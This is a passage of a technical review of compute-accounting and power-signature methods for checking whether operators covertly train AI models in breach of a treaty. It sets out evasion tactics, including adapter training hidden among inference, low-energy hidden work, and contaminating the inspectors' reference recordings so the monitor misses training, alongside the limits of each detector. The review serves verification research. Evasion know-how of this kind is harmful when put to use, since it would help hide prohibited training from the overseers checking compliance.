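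Exempting small jobs could spare most scientists from inspections. On Perlmutter, 85% of jobs used a single node with four chips. By the treaty proposal's arithmetic, four H100s would need about a month to reach 10^22 FLOP and eight years to reach 10^24. A verifier could leave jobs of that size alone if the network kept them from exchanging data and the rules prohibited one job from continuing another's training. About 11,500 larger jobs a month would still need some kind of check.

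## How declared work changes what can be hidden

The detectors described so far sort a chip's activity into training, inference and other work. An agreement can also require the operator to declare every job, so that the verifier can check whether the chips' energy use and electrical signals match the declaration. An operator who wants to train covertly then has to fit the training into whatever energy use and signals the declared work doesn't explain.

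Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting and describe three ways to do it with off-chip sensors. The simplest is to assume that the declared work ran as efficiently as possible and look for leftover chip-hours. This can make honest operators look guilty. If the verifier assumes that the work ran at 50% of the chips' peak speed, but an honest operator reached only 35%, then 30% of that operator's chip time will look unexplained. The verifier could instead estimate the number of operations from the energy used, or compare the chips' signals with those the declared jobs should produce. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* examines the energy estimate, and a later paper by Kimpson alone tests the signal comparison.

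### Why one energy reading fits many workloads

A chip uses much of its energy switching bits between 0 and 1, so an operation takes more energy when the numbers are longer or their bits change more often. A verifier therefore can't learn how many operations the chip has done by dividing the total energy by a fixed amount per operation.

Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy used per operation on an A100 by multiplying matrices of the same size in five number formats with six kinds of data. Energy use was highest for 32-bit numbers chosen to flip as many bits as possible, at 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, and lowest for 8-bit zeros, at 0.786 picojoules. One joule could therefore power anywhere from 51 billion to 1.27 trillion operations.

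Most of the difference came from the number format, which changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. The data changed it by a factor of 1.9, and keeping the numbers in on-chip memory saved only about 4%. Voltage also matters, because a chip needs a higher voltage to run at a higher clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues could not control the clock, so they estimated from device physics that voltage contributes another factor of about 1.5.

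Knowing the declared number format helps the verifier a lot. For 16-bit numbers, measured energy use ranged only from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, but the verifier still cannot tell a small amount of energy-intensive work from twice as much low-energy work. The chip also draws power when idle, from 63 watts on a cold chip to 96 watts just after a heavy job. After allowing for meter error, Kimpson and colleagues treated 41.2 watts of this overhead as uncertain.

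### How the energy bound works

An operator can hide work in the gap between the most energy the declared work could have used and the least it needed.

1. Calculate the highest energy that an honest run could use, assuming expensive data and high overhead. A reading below this level gives the verifier no reason to object.
2. Calculate the lowest energy that the same declared work could use, assuming cheap data and low overhead. The difference between the two is the slack.
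3. Divide the slack by the lowest possible energy per hidden operation. This gives the most hidden operations that the energy reading allows.
4. Calculate how many hidden operations would fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The bound is the smaller of the two numbers.

As a fraction of what the chip could do at its peak speed in the declared format, the bound is

β = the smaller of [h × (r_high − r_low) + ΔP/F] / q and (1 − h) × γ

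Here h is the share of peak capacity that the declared work uses. The energy per declared operation lies between r_low and r_high, ΔP is the uncertain overhead power, F is the peak speed, and q is the lowest energy per hidden operation. The factor γ is how many times faster the chip runs in the hidden work's number format than in the declared work's.

To find q, Kimpson and colleagues added increasing amounts of 8-bit work to a fixed 10-second schedule and measured how much energy use rose. Each extra operation on zeros took 0.51 picojoules. This is less than the 0.786 picojoules in the earlier experiment because it excludes the power the chip would have drawn anyway.

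#### A half-used machine

Suppose an A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the operator declares work that uses half of this capacity for 10 seconds, or 1,560 trillion operations. This work would take between 1,716 and 3,416 joules. That range leaves about 1,700 joules of slack, and the uncertain overhead adds 412. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, the total would power about 4,140 trillion hidden operations, or 1.33 times what the chip can do in 10 seconds.

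However, the chip does not have time for that many. The declared work takes at least five of the 10 seconds, and in the remaining five the chip can do at most 3,120 trillion 8-bit operations, since it runs twice as fast in that format. A chip declared as half used could therefore hide as many operations as it could do in 16-bit format at full speed over the whole 10 seconds.

The bound is highest when the energy limit and the time limit are equal, which happens when the declared work uses 42% of capacity.

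| Declared use of the chip | Limit from energy | Limit from time | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

An honest operator could lower the bound by keeping the chip's arithmetic units busy, but this is difficult with inference because memory speed limits decode. The bound may also be higher for inference than the table suggests, because the measured range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules comes from large matrix multiplications, which rarely wait for memory. Kimpson and colleagues expect memory traffic to matter much more for work that does wait for memory.

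### How much a cheating run hid

The worst case of 1.16 may be impossible in practice, because it combines the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work. To test how much work could really be hidden, Kimpson and colleagues compared honest and cheating runs that used about the same amount of energy in 10 seconds. The honest run did its declared work on data that took a lot of energy to process, then idled. The cheating run did the same number of declared operations on data that took less energy, and used the energy it saved for undeclared 8-bit work.

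The largest amount of hidden work that passed the energy check was 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The declared work used 21.6% of capacity, and the formula gives a limit of 0.72 at that level. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

The 0.41 figure overstates how much training an operator could hide, because the hidden operations took only 0.54 picojoules each, about as little as multiplying zeros, which computes nothing useful. Kimpson and colleagues also measured an 8-bit version of a language model's layer running on real text, and each operation took at least 2.53 picojoules. At 2.53 picojoules per operation, the same energy would have been enough for only about 0.09 of a machine's worth of training.

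### Tightening the bound

The verifier can lower the bound by learning more about the declared work and by ruling out hidden work that would be useless to the operator. The conditions in each row of this table also apply to all the rows below it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest hidden share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at the operator's clock speed | 0.34 |
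| Hidden work takes at least as much energy per operation as the measured language-model layer | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead cannot be as low as a cold chip's | 0.059 |

Re-running helps because the verifier uses the same data as the operator, so the operator can no longer claim that low-energy work used a lot of energy. The verifier's chip may still use a different amount of energy per operation than the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assumed a gap of 0.05 picojoules per operation. They found smaller differences among A100s, which would give a bound of about 0.3, but did not measure differences between chip models. A gap of 0.2 picojoules would raise the bound to about 0.54.

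The main obstacle is the chip's clock speed. If the verifier does not know it, re-running the work leaves the bound at about 1, because the operator may have run the chip at a different voltage. An antenna might detect the clock speed from the chip's electromagnetic emissions, but Kimpson and colleagues say that no method is ready yet. Everything from the second row down therefore depends on a capability that verifiers do not have.

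The assumption about useful work requires no re-running. By itself, it lowers the worst case from 1.16 to about 0.40 when 2.53 picojoules is put into the original formula. If all the conditions in the table hold except that the clock speed is unknown, the formula gives roughly 0.3.

In the earlier example, an undisguised run reached half of the chip's peak speed, so training with a hidden share of 0.4 took 1.25 times as long. With a share of 0.3, it would take about 1.7 times as long, and with a share of 0.059, about 8.5 times as long.

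Knowing the clock speed therefore helps the verifier far more than the other refinements that require re-running. But even the lowest bound would allow a violation at a large site. If it held for each of 10,000 A100s, their hidden work could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty text in about nine weeks, compared with about one week for an undisguised run.

The bound could be higher at a real data center. Kimpson and colleagues used the A100's own energy counter, while an external meter would also measure power-conversion losses and perhaps cooling. If that added 50 watts of uncertainty per chip, the formula's lowest bound would roughly double, to 0.12. They also don't give a bound for many chips, where the operator could choose how to divide the declared work among them.

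The assumption about useful hidden work is also uncertain. The 2.53 picojoule figure comes from two configurations of one model's layer, not from a training step. Kimpson and colleagues also considered the case where hidden training has to use 16-bit numbers, which would lower the first row to 0.66 and the second to 0.23. That restriction is plausible on an A100, but the verifier could not safely assume it on newer chips that can train with 8-bit floating-point numbers.

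### Checking that the declared work ran

All these bounds assume that the operator did the declared work. A false declaration makes hiding easier, because the verifier allows energy and time for work that never happened. For example, falsely declaring work equal to 10% of an A100's capacity would free enough energy for hidden work of up to about 9%, more than the 5.9% that the tightest bound allows.

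Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could inflate its declared computing by counting the same work more than once or including operations that its program never needed to run. It could also declare answers it had predicted using less computing than running the model would take. They suggest looking for duplicate jobs, checking the code for unused operations and requiring the operator to reproduce the model's intermediate results. They expect unused operations to be the hardest to deal with.

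For inference, the verifier can re-run a sample of the declared requests, although an honest operator's answers may still differ from the verifier's. *DiFR* (2025) describes a way to compare the answers when both runs use the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. The method could reliably detect from 300 tokens of output that an operator had compressed a model to 4-bit numbers. This helps with compute accounting because running a compressed model while declaring the full one would free capacity for training.

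Checking a declared answer can be much faster than generating it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that the verifier can feed the prompt and the answer through the model together, as in prefill, and check every token in parallel.

A correct answer does not show when or how the operator computed it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs for inference on models of up to 70 billion parameters. These proofs check the model's computation in a standard form, but the paper cautions that they are not evidence that the original run took place. The verifier therefore also needs a reliable record of when the chips received the requests and returned the answers.

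### A monitor that learns only the declared work

An energy total does not show how power draw changed from moment to moment. A verifier can use those changes by recording the signal of each permitted job and comparing later signals with the recording, as Scher and Thiergart proposed in 2024. Inspectors would get temporary access to the operator's code, confirm that the chips were running a permitted job, and record its power draw or other signals. They would leave the sensors in place and return when the signals no longer matched or the operator introduced a new kind of job.

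Kimpson tested the idea with a current probe on one Nvidia H200 and published the results in November 2026. The tests produced 23.4 hours of recordings over 62 runs, and all the AI work used a language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was decode, prefill and leaving the chip idle.

The monitor divides the recording into five-second windows and reduces each to 25 numbers that describe the signal's shape, not its strength. It then scores each window with an isolation forest, a collection of trees that repeatedly split the data at random. A window that differs from the recordings of declared work tends to end up alone after only a few splits, which gives it a high anomaly score.

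The threshold is the value that 5% of windows in separate recordings of declared work exceed. A new window starts every second, and the monitor raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold. The monitor doesn't need any examples of AI training.

Kimpson tried five disguises: alternating training with inference, running the two side by side, changing the timing of steps, padding, and lowering the chip's power limit. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of windows for each disguise. On a separate test day, it also detected all 188 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, that Kimpson inserted into declared inference. The median delay before a new alarm was 3 seconds.

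Kimpson counted 188 episodes as detected, but in 47 of them an alarm was already on when the episode began, presumably left over from an earlier one. The other 141 each raised a new alarm, which is a strong result for episodes this short.

The false-alarm rate is much less certain. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip ran decode for only half an hour of that time and was idle for the rest. Decode produced no alarms, but half an hour is so short that this is statistically consistent with a rate as high as 6.3 an hour. Even one alarm every 8.8 hours would mean about 27,000 a day across 10,000 chips.

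### Why declared work is harder to imitate

An operator can evade a detector that separates training from inference by making training look enough like any workload the detector accepts, but evading the declared-work monitor requires matching particular jobs on particular chips. Training disguised as an unfamiliar scientific program might get past the detector, but it would set off the monitor because the program is not in the declaration.

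In an example from Scher and Thiergart, training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20%. Halving the training speed would make the averages match but double the training time. Matching the average would not be enough if the monitor compares the shape of the signal with recordings of one specific model. Imitating that shape should require more cover work or leave the operator fewer ways to train.

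This is a good argument, but nobody has measured how much more computing such a disguise would require. In Kimpson's side-by-side runs, training was supposed to get 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, but Kimpson doesn't report how much training the chip completed. If training ran at those fractions of its normal speed, it would take between 33% and 300% longer. The monitor caught all three runs, so these figures estimate the slowdown from a disguise that failed, not the computing a successful one would require.

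The declared-work monitor has a smaller advantage over ordinary classifiers than the argument suggests. A classifier that learned from examples of training on the same chip also detected all 188 episodes, so the monitor's advantage in this experiment was that it did not need those examples. That advantage could matter more when a verifier has to use a classifier built elsewhere. Kimpson trained two such classifiers on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings. One flagged every window of declared prefill, and the other completely missed one of the side-by-side runs.

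The argument also requires a narrow declaration. Kimpson declared one small model with a steady load, whereas a large company might declare dozens of models with constantly changing numbers of users. With each addition, the monitor must accept more signals, and one of them may be easier to imitate while training. Kimpson did not test how detection changes as the declaration grows.

A matching signal does not prove that the operator did the declared amount of work. Baker and colleagues suggest that an operator might complete a job in fewer chip-hours while keeping the same physical signature. Kimpson's monitor would be poorly suited to detecting this, because it does not use the signal's strength and the probe cannot measure total energy. A verifier could check the amount of work by using a power meter and re-running some of the work.

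### Training beside declared inference

Running training and inference side by side was the disguise that came closest to evading the monitor. Both programs stay in the chip's memory, and the chip's software switches between them. If inference leaves capacity unused, training can use some of it, but Kimpson did not measure how much training slowed inference.

The monitor flagged every window from the three side-by-side runs, but one run's lowest score was 0.658, only slightly above the threshold of 0.629. Kimpson estimated how much the threshold might vary with the recordings used to set it, and the upper end of the range was 0.641. A somewhat different recording of declared work could therefore bring the threshold close to this run's scores. On the test day, 0.6% of decode windows scored higher than the run's lowest window.

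There was only one run at each training share, and none of the 188 episodes used this disguise. The monitor caught every episode, but that result therefore applies only to training that alternates with inference. Kimpson also used the side-by-side runs while developing the monitor, so they are a weaker test of how it would perform on new recordings.

Kimpson did not test disguises that were adapted to the monitor. A determined operator could study which signals the monitor used and adjust the training to resemble the declared work more closely. Kimpson also did not test LoRA updates hidden among long stretches of inference, the hardest disguise for Gargiulo and Kulp's original detector. The inserted training episodes lasted at least five seconds, so the results provide little evidence about updates that take only a small fraction of a window.

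### When the recordings are wrong

The monitor depends completely on its reference recordings. When Kimpson built a version whose recordings included only decode, its alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Such a monitor would be useless, but the verifier would at least know that something was wrong.

Other mistakes produce no warning. The monitor uses one set of recordings to learn what declared work looks like and another to set its threshold. When the two sets did not match, the threshold could rise so far that hidden training passed as declared work. In one test, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and every window of side-by-side training. It also raised no alarms on decode or idle time, so a verifier who looked only at false alarms would have thought it was working perfectly.

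An operator could cause the same kind of failure deliberately by training while the inspectors make their recordings. Kimpson found that contaminating either set, sometimes by only a small amount, could hide later training without causing false alarms. The disguise would then require extra computing only during the recordings, and the operator could later train in the same way with no slowdown beyond that of sharing the chip.

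The reliability of the recordings therefore matters more than a small improvement in the detector. Kimpson compares the problem to checking nuclear warheads against a template, where inspectors must first establish that the template came from a real warhead.

#### Getting recordings that a verifier can trust

The most important remedy is for inspectors to witness the recordings and check that the chips are running only the declared work. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may find it hard to confirm that the code they see is the code the chips are running. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that, because the access is sensitive, inspectors might have to live on site and limit communication with their home countries for a time.

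Scher and Thiergart expect a model to produce a similar signal whether it is answering questions about sports or cybersecurity, so the operator could use harmless prompts during the recordings instead of showing inspectors everything. But inspectors would have to return whenever a new model or a major software change altered the signal, which could become a large burden for an operator that updates its models often.

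The recordings should cover several days. In a small exploratory test, Kimpson made references from about four minutes of decode on a single day, and they flagged an average of 29% of decode windows from other days. The full set of recordings, made over several sessions, flagged only 5 of 850 decode windows, all at the very start of a run. Five days of measurements cannot show whether a reference would remain accurate for months, or after someone replaced a power supply.

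The measuring equipment could also affect the results. Kimpson's recorder had no filter to remove fluctuations too fast for it to measure correctly. When the chip was idle, these fluctuations could have made up most of the recorded signal. Idle recordings helped set the threshold, so a verifier using different equipment would need to recheck it.

The verifier should also run known training periodically to check that the monitor detects it. This would have exposed the silent failure caused by mismatched recordings, because that version flagged only 0.17% of windows of undisguised training, compared with 100% for the working version. Testing only with ordinary training would miss some failures. In one test with contaminated recordings, the monitor still recognized ordinary training but missed training that ran beside inference. The test runs therefore have to include training that closely resembles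 the declared work, so the verifier still needs examples of disguised training even though the monitor does not learn from them.

The verifier could instead make the reference recordings on its own chips. The operator would then have fewer chances to contaminate them, but differences between chips could cause false alarms. Baker and colleagues also warn that someone could have tampered with the hardware. Kimpson made all the recordings on the chip that the monitor watched, so they do not show how well a reference made on one chip would work on another.

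An alarm means only that the chip did something unlike the recordings. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs, and it also flagged training runs that discarded every update and so never changed the model. Its score was no higher for training than for other undeclared work. An agreement that relies on this monitor must therefore require operators to declare everything, including maintenance and small experiments, and must give inspectors a way to find out what caused an alarm.

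## Comparing the cost with the chance of detection over a whole run

Most of the detection rates so far apply to a single window of five seconds to five minutes, but a large training run lasts for weeks or months, and the verifier needs only one convincing alarm in that time. How much this helps the verifier depends on whether a disguise that works in one window also tends to work in the next.

### From windows to a verdict

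In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues found that extreme variation in the work per step hid more windows from the facility meter than any other disguise they tested. This variation can be raised-average, which increases the average work per update, or constant-average, which does not.

Constant-average variation hid 73% of five-minute windows. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 runs using this variation and applied a test strict enough to avoid flagging honest facilities, 13% of the runs lasted the whole day without an alarm. If the windows were independent, the chance of hiding all 12 windows in an hour would be 0.73^12, or about 2%, and the chance of hiding all 288 in a day would be less than one in 10^39.

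The simple calculation is misleading because all windows in a run share the same basic step rate and background load. At some step rates, the tracker flagged only 1–7% of windows, and in 15 of the 200 runs it flagged 2% or fewer. The 73% is an average over runs that were easy to detect and runs that were almost undetectable.

An honest facility also produces about three flagged windows a day, so Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows as follows:

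1. Compare the window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows that contain no main training run. If n of them score at least as high, set p = (1 + n)/5001.
2. Convert p into e = 1/(2√p).
3. Multiply a running total, which starts at 1, by e.
4. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds 1,000.

A window that scores higher than 99% of the honest ones multiplies the total by about 5, and a typical honest window multiplies it by about 0.7. The largest possible multiplier is 35, so an alarm takes at least two windows, or ten minutes.

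The number e is an e-value, which *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) defines as a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 when nothing is wrong. An ordinary significance test loses its guarantee if someone keeps checking the result and stops when it looks interesting. With e-values, if an honest facility's windows are independent of one another, the chance that its total ever exceeds 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches.

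The test flagged 68% of the runs with raised-average variation within an hour, 95% within three hours and all of them within six. For constant-average variation, it flagged 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. In 25 of the runs not flagged within a day, the total tended to shrink, so this test would not have flagged them however long it continued.

Counting flagged windows over the whole run might still catch some of them. If the tracker flags 2% of a run's windows instead of the honest 1%, it would produce about six flags in a day instead of three, which could easily be chance. Over 116 days, it would produce about 670 instead of 330. Kimpson and colleagues tried counting flagged windows, but only over a single day, and this caught fewer runs than multiplying e-values. Counting for months would require the verifier to know the facility's honest rate very precisely,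 because another facility might have a rate of 2% for innocent reasons.

Fixing the observation time in advance is not always worse. *The Price of Peeking* (2026), a study of tests for secrets leaked through a chip's electromagnetic emissions, found that a test with a fixed endpoint needed fewer recordings than one that allowed continuous checking.

The 13% survival rate is an average over randomly chosen step rates, so it doesn't measure a careful operator's chance of escape. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator knows the detector. An operator who could also choose the step rate would pick one at which the disguise works, and might then escape most of the time. However, each simulated run's basic step rate and background stayed fixed all day. Over several months, hardware faults or changes to the run could make it easier to detect.

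No one has tested the on-chip counters or the current probe on long disguised runs. Rahman and Tajdari's retrained detector caught 59% of low-utilization training. If it caught 59% of the windows in every run, the verifier would have strong evidence within minutes. If it caught nearly every window in 59% of runs and almost none in the rest, many runs could stay hidden for months.

### What a longer run adds

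Overhead lengthens the run, which gives the verifier more time to detect it. With 93% more compute, a 60-day run takes about 116 days on the same chips. Random pauses would lengthen it to 155 days, and raised-average variation to 220.

The extra days make little difference to the facility test, which flags some runs within hours and might never flag others. They matter more for inspections and other evidence that does not depend on the step rate. If random inspections had a 10% chance each month of finding the training, they would find a 60-day run about 19% of the time and a 116-day run about 33% of the time.

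An operator with spare chips could instead finish in 60 days by using 1.93 times as many chips. The training would then take up more of the site, so inspectors and meters could detect it in more places.

### False alarms over months

If each of the 60 switchboard meters suggested earlier for Meta's data center had a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, inspectors would get about 170 false alarms a day.

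*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) revisits an argument from 2000 that intrusion detection needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate, and finds that people still lack a clear idea of how low that rate must be. Suppose a facility trains covertly on one day in 1,000, using constant-average variation. Only about 3% of the flagged windows would come from those days. If the verifier ran the combined test once a day, about 47% of its alarms would be real.

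The verifier has to restart the test regularly because an honest facility's total keeps shrinking. It typically drops by about 30% per window, but occasional high scores partly offset this, so over many windows it shrinks by the equivalent of about 18% per window. After a day the total is around 10^-24, and even undisguised training that began then would need more than an hour to bring it back to 1. With daily restarts, each meter would have at most about one false alarm in 1,000 days, so 60 meters would have at most about one every 17 days. Kimpson and colleagues found three false alarms in 2,000 simulated honest days, slightly more than the two they expected.

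Combining windows removes random false alarms but makes systematic ones worse. If a permitted program has a rhythm like training's, it will raise the total in window after window and set off an alarm within hours. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms at a real facility could be correlated in this way.

*Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) shows how large this mistake can be in studies that take many measurements from each participant. In 70–80% of simulations, instead of the intended 5%, a test that treated the measurements as independent found an effect that did not exist. Adding participants did not help. A verifier likewise has to check its false-alarm rate on many different honest facilities, because thousands of windows from one facility may all reflect the same local conditions.

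### The comparison in one table

Extra time in this table is the total increase in running time on the same chips, including time spent on any extra training tokens. The rates for the counters and the probe come from detectors trained on other disguises but not on the one in that row. The facility tracker and the declared-work monitor were not trained on any disguises.

| Detector and disguise | Extra time | Windows flagged | Runs flagged | Hardware | Model size |
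|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility meter: random pauses | 159% | 76% | Not tested | Simulated facility; time measured on one A100 | Not given |
| Facility meter: raised-average variation | 267% | 45% | 100% within six hours | Simulated facility; learning measured on one A100 | 30 million |
| Facility meter: constant-average variation | 93% (81% retuned) | 27% | 87% within a day | Simulated facility; learning measured on one A100 | 30 million |
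| Facility meter: filling the pauses | About 5% or less, from other studies | 100% | Not tested | Simulated facility; time measured at Microsoft and Meta | Not given |
| Facility meter: storing energy | None expected | Not tested | Not tested | None | None |
| Probe: throttling | 64–72% | 100% | Not tested | One H200 | 4–21 billion |
| Probe: dilution with inference | 93–128% | 99–100% | Not tested | One H200 | 4–21 billion |
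| Probe: split update | 39–126% | 100% | Not tested | One H200 | 4–21 billion |
| Probe: adapter among inference | 51–226% | 48–88% (98–100% with the added rule) | Not tested | One H200 | 4–21 billion |
| Counters: low-utilization training | Not measured | 59% | Not tested | One chip at a time | Not given |
| Counters: dilution with inference | 67–667%, estimated | 87% | Not tested | One chip at a time | Not given |
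| Counters: idle padding | 0–1,900%, estimated | 98% | Not tested | One chip at a time | Not given |
| Counters: imitating non-AI work | Not measured | 99% | Not tested | One chip at a time | Not given |
| Counters: adapter among inference | Not measured | 43% | Not tested | One chip at a time | Not given |
| Counters: dilution on several chips | Not measured | 99.6% | Not tested | Up to eight chips | Not given |
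| Declared-work monitor: alternating with inference | Not measured | At least 99.9% | All 188 short episodes | One H200 | 168 million |
| Declared-work monitor: beside inference | 33–300%, estimated | 100% | Not tested | One H200 | 168 million |
| No detector tested: fine-tuning with forward passes alone | About zero on some tasks | Not tested | Not tested | Various | Up to 14 billion |

The probe's extra times come from four models, while its detection rates come from all 17. The row on filling the pauses combines timings from real clusters with a detection rate from a simulation, so it does not describe any single experiment.

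Against the facility meter, constant-average variation hides more windows than random pauses or raised-average variation and takes less extra time. Filling the pauses takes much less time, but it hid nothing in the simulation. Milder variation in the work per step might suit an operator who needs only a little concealment, but how much it would impair learning is unknown. Energy storage could make all of these disguises unnecessary.

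Only training an adapter among inference hid a substantial share of recordings from the probe. Of the four models that Gargiulo and Kulp timed, this disguise added less time than throttling or dilution for the largest, but the most time for the smallest. None of the four disguises helps the operator much against the rule that checks for the optimizer update.

The counters do not allow such a comparison, because Rahman and Tajdari did not measure the slowdowns.

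### Who adapts last

A detection rate also depends on whether the operator or the verifier adapted last. In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed new disguises and then retrained the detector. The table gives the share of disguised training that each version of the detector caught.

| New disguises | Detector from before the round | Retrained on other disguises | Retrained on these disguises |
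|---|---|---|---|
| Changing how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% | 100% |
| Saving memory or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% | 100% |
| Passing training off as inference | 48–57% | 87–100% | 100% |
| Combined disguises on one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% | 100% |
| Disguises on several chips | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Disguises designed with knowledge of the detector | 6–100% | 43–87% | 100% |

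When the operator acted after the detector was trained, some disguises usually escaped detection. The detection rates after retraining on other disguises are a better guide for a verifier, which would know about many disguises but perhaps not the one in use. The lowest of those rates were for the operator who had studied the detector.

Rahman and Tajdari call that final round a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its detector. But they released their detector to the public, so a developer could get it without stealing it. Kimpson and colleagues more cautiously assume that the operator knows the detector's settings, its threshold and the type of meter. A country that could face sanctions over an alarm might well insist on knowing how the detector works.

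In the final round, the operator also built its disguises to defeat the fourth-round detector, but the 43–87% rates come from a version retrained afterwards. Rahman and Tajdari did not let the operator adapt to that version, and they list more rounds of this kind as future work.

The other studies allowed less adaptation:

- Gargiulo and Kulp did not let the operator respond to the rule they added for the disguise that still escaped.
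- Kimpson and colleagues tried 46 settings of eight disguises against the facility tracker, one disguise at a time. They did not test combinations.
- Kimpson did not adapt any disguise to the declared-work monitor.

Retraining a detector can also harm honest operators by raising more false alarms. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's detector, and the version that learned only from undisguised work missed a side-by-side run but flagged just 2.4% of permitted prefill. The version that also learned from disguised training caught that run but flagged all permitted prefill. The original detector might do better, because the rebuilt one was less accurate even on the original recordings and the two teams used different recording equipment. Still, a verifier has to check the false-alarm rate again each time it retrains the detector.

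A verifier that stores its readings can rescore them with a better detector after the operator can no longer change the disguise, but by then the model may already be trained. Late detection would still support sanctions, and the threat of sanctions may deter some operators.

### Do the costs add up across several monitors?

Rahman and Tajdari argue that monitoring at the chip, cluster and facility forces an operator to evade every layer at once, and that the overhead of doing so adds up. They cite O'Gara and colleagues, who argue that using several defenses against hardware tampering makes an attacker less likely to get past all of them, but do not say that the overhead adds up.

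The best evidence for layered monitoring comes from Rahman and Tajdari's measurements at the wall socket. During several disguises, power use outside the graphics chip rose from the usual 68–80 watts to 180–230 watts. The chip's own counters did not record this extra processor power, so a wall meter could reveal what they miss.

But the wall meter helped least with the disguises that the counters were worst at detecting. The four kinds of disguise with high processor power were disrupted timing, online learning, dilution and restructured gradient accumulation. The retrained counters already caught 87% of dilution cases and every case of the other three. Low-utilization training, which the counters often missed, was not among the four. The wall measurements also did not cover the disguises from the final round.

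At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra 100 to 160 watts costs about $90 to $140 a year, compared with about $30,000 for an H100. The extra power use gives the verifier another clue but adds little to the cost of the disguise. A better-written disguise might need less processor work, and a busy inference server could have high processor use for innocent reasons.

The total training time depends on how many disguises the operator needs. Suppose one disguise adds 40% to the training time and hides a run from the chip's counters, while another adds 60% and hides it from a facility meter. If the operator needs both and they do not interfere with each other, the run takes 1.4 × 1.6 = 2.24 times as long. If the second disguise also hides the run from the counters, the run takes only 1.6 times as long, so checking the counters as well as the meter adds no training time.

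Some disguises seem to work against more than one detector. Training an adapter among inference was the hardest disguise to detect both for the counters and for the probe before Gargiulo and Kulp added their rule. Energy storage could defeat a facility meter without using any chip time, so it might add nothing to the computing cost.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the miss rates of several layers can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently. The counters missed 57% of adapter training among inference, and the probe missed 12–52% without the added rule, which multiply to a combined miss rate of 7–30%. If the same runs tended to escape both detectors, the combined rate could be as high as 12–52%, in which case the counters would add nothing. These rates also come from separate studies with different versions of the disguise, and nobody has used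 both instruments on the same run.

More layers can also mean more false alarms. Suppose two independent detectors each catch 90% of training and wrongly flag 1% of permitted work. If the verifier acts when either one raises an alarm, it catches 99% of training but wrongly flags about 2% of permitted work. If it acts only when both do, it wrongly flags only 0.01% of permitted work but catches 81% of training.

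Layers are most useful when one supplies information that another needs. For example, Kimpson and colleagues suggest in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* an antenna that might reveal clock speed, and knowing the clock speed would make a power meter's readings much more informative.

### Are defenders favored?

Rahman and Tajdari make a good case that defenders are "structurally favored". Their retrained detector caught more than 90% of training in 15 of 20 families of disguise it had not been trained on, and 99.6–100% when the disguised training ran on several chips. Frontier training needs thousands of chips, so the hardest cases to detect may matter least.

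An operator also has to maintain a disguise for the whole run, while the verifier can train a detector once, use it at many sites and add instruments later.

One objection to this conclusion is that an operator needs only one disguise that works, so averages across disguises are not very relevant. The retrained counters averaged 92.2% accuracy across all the unseen disguises, but their detection rate against the hardest one was only 42.6%.

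The tests also covered few disguises and little hardware. Rahman and Tajdari tested four disguises on several chips, and the detector caught nearly all of the disguised training. Even if those four were a random sample of the disguises an operator might try, catching all four would be consistent with about half of all such disguises succeeding. The sample was not random, because the researchers who built the detector also invented the disguises. A state could have a much larger team work for months, and could rewrite low-level chip programs that none of these researchers changed.

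These experiments give good reason to think that a verifier has the advantage over an operator who uses a known disguise or a similar one, provided the readings are trustworthy. They do not show that the verifier has the advantage over an operator who owns the hardware, has a copy of the current detector and can keep testing new disguises until one works.
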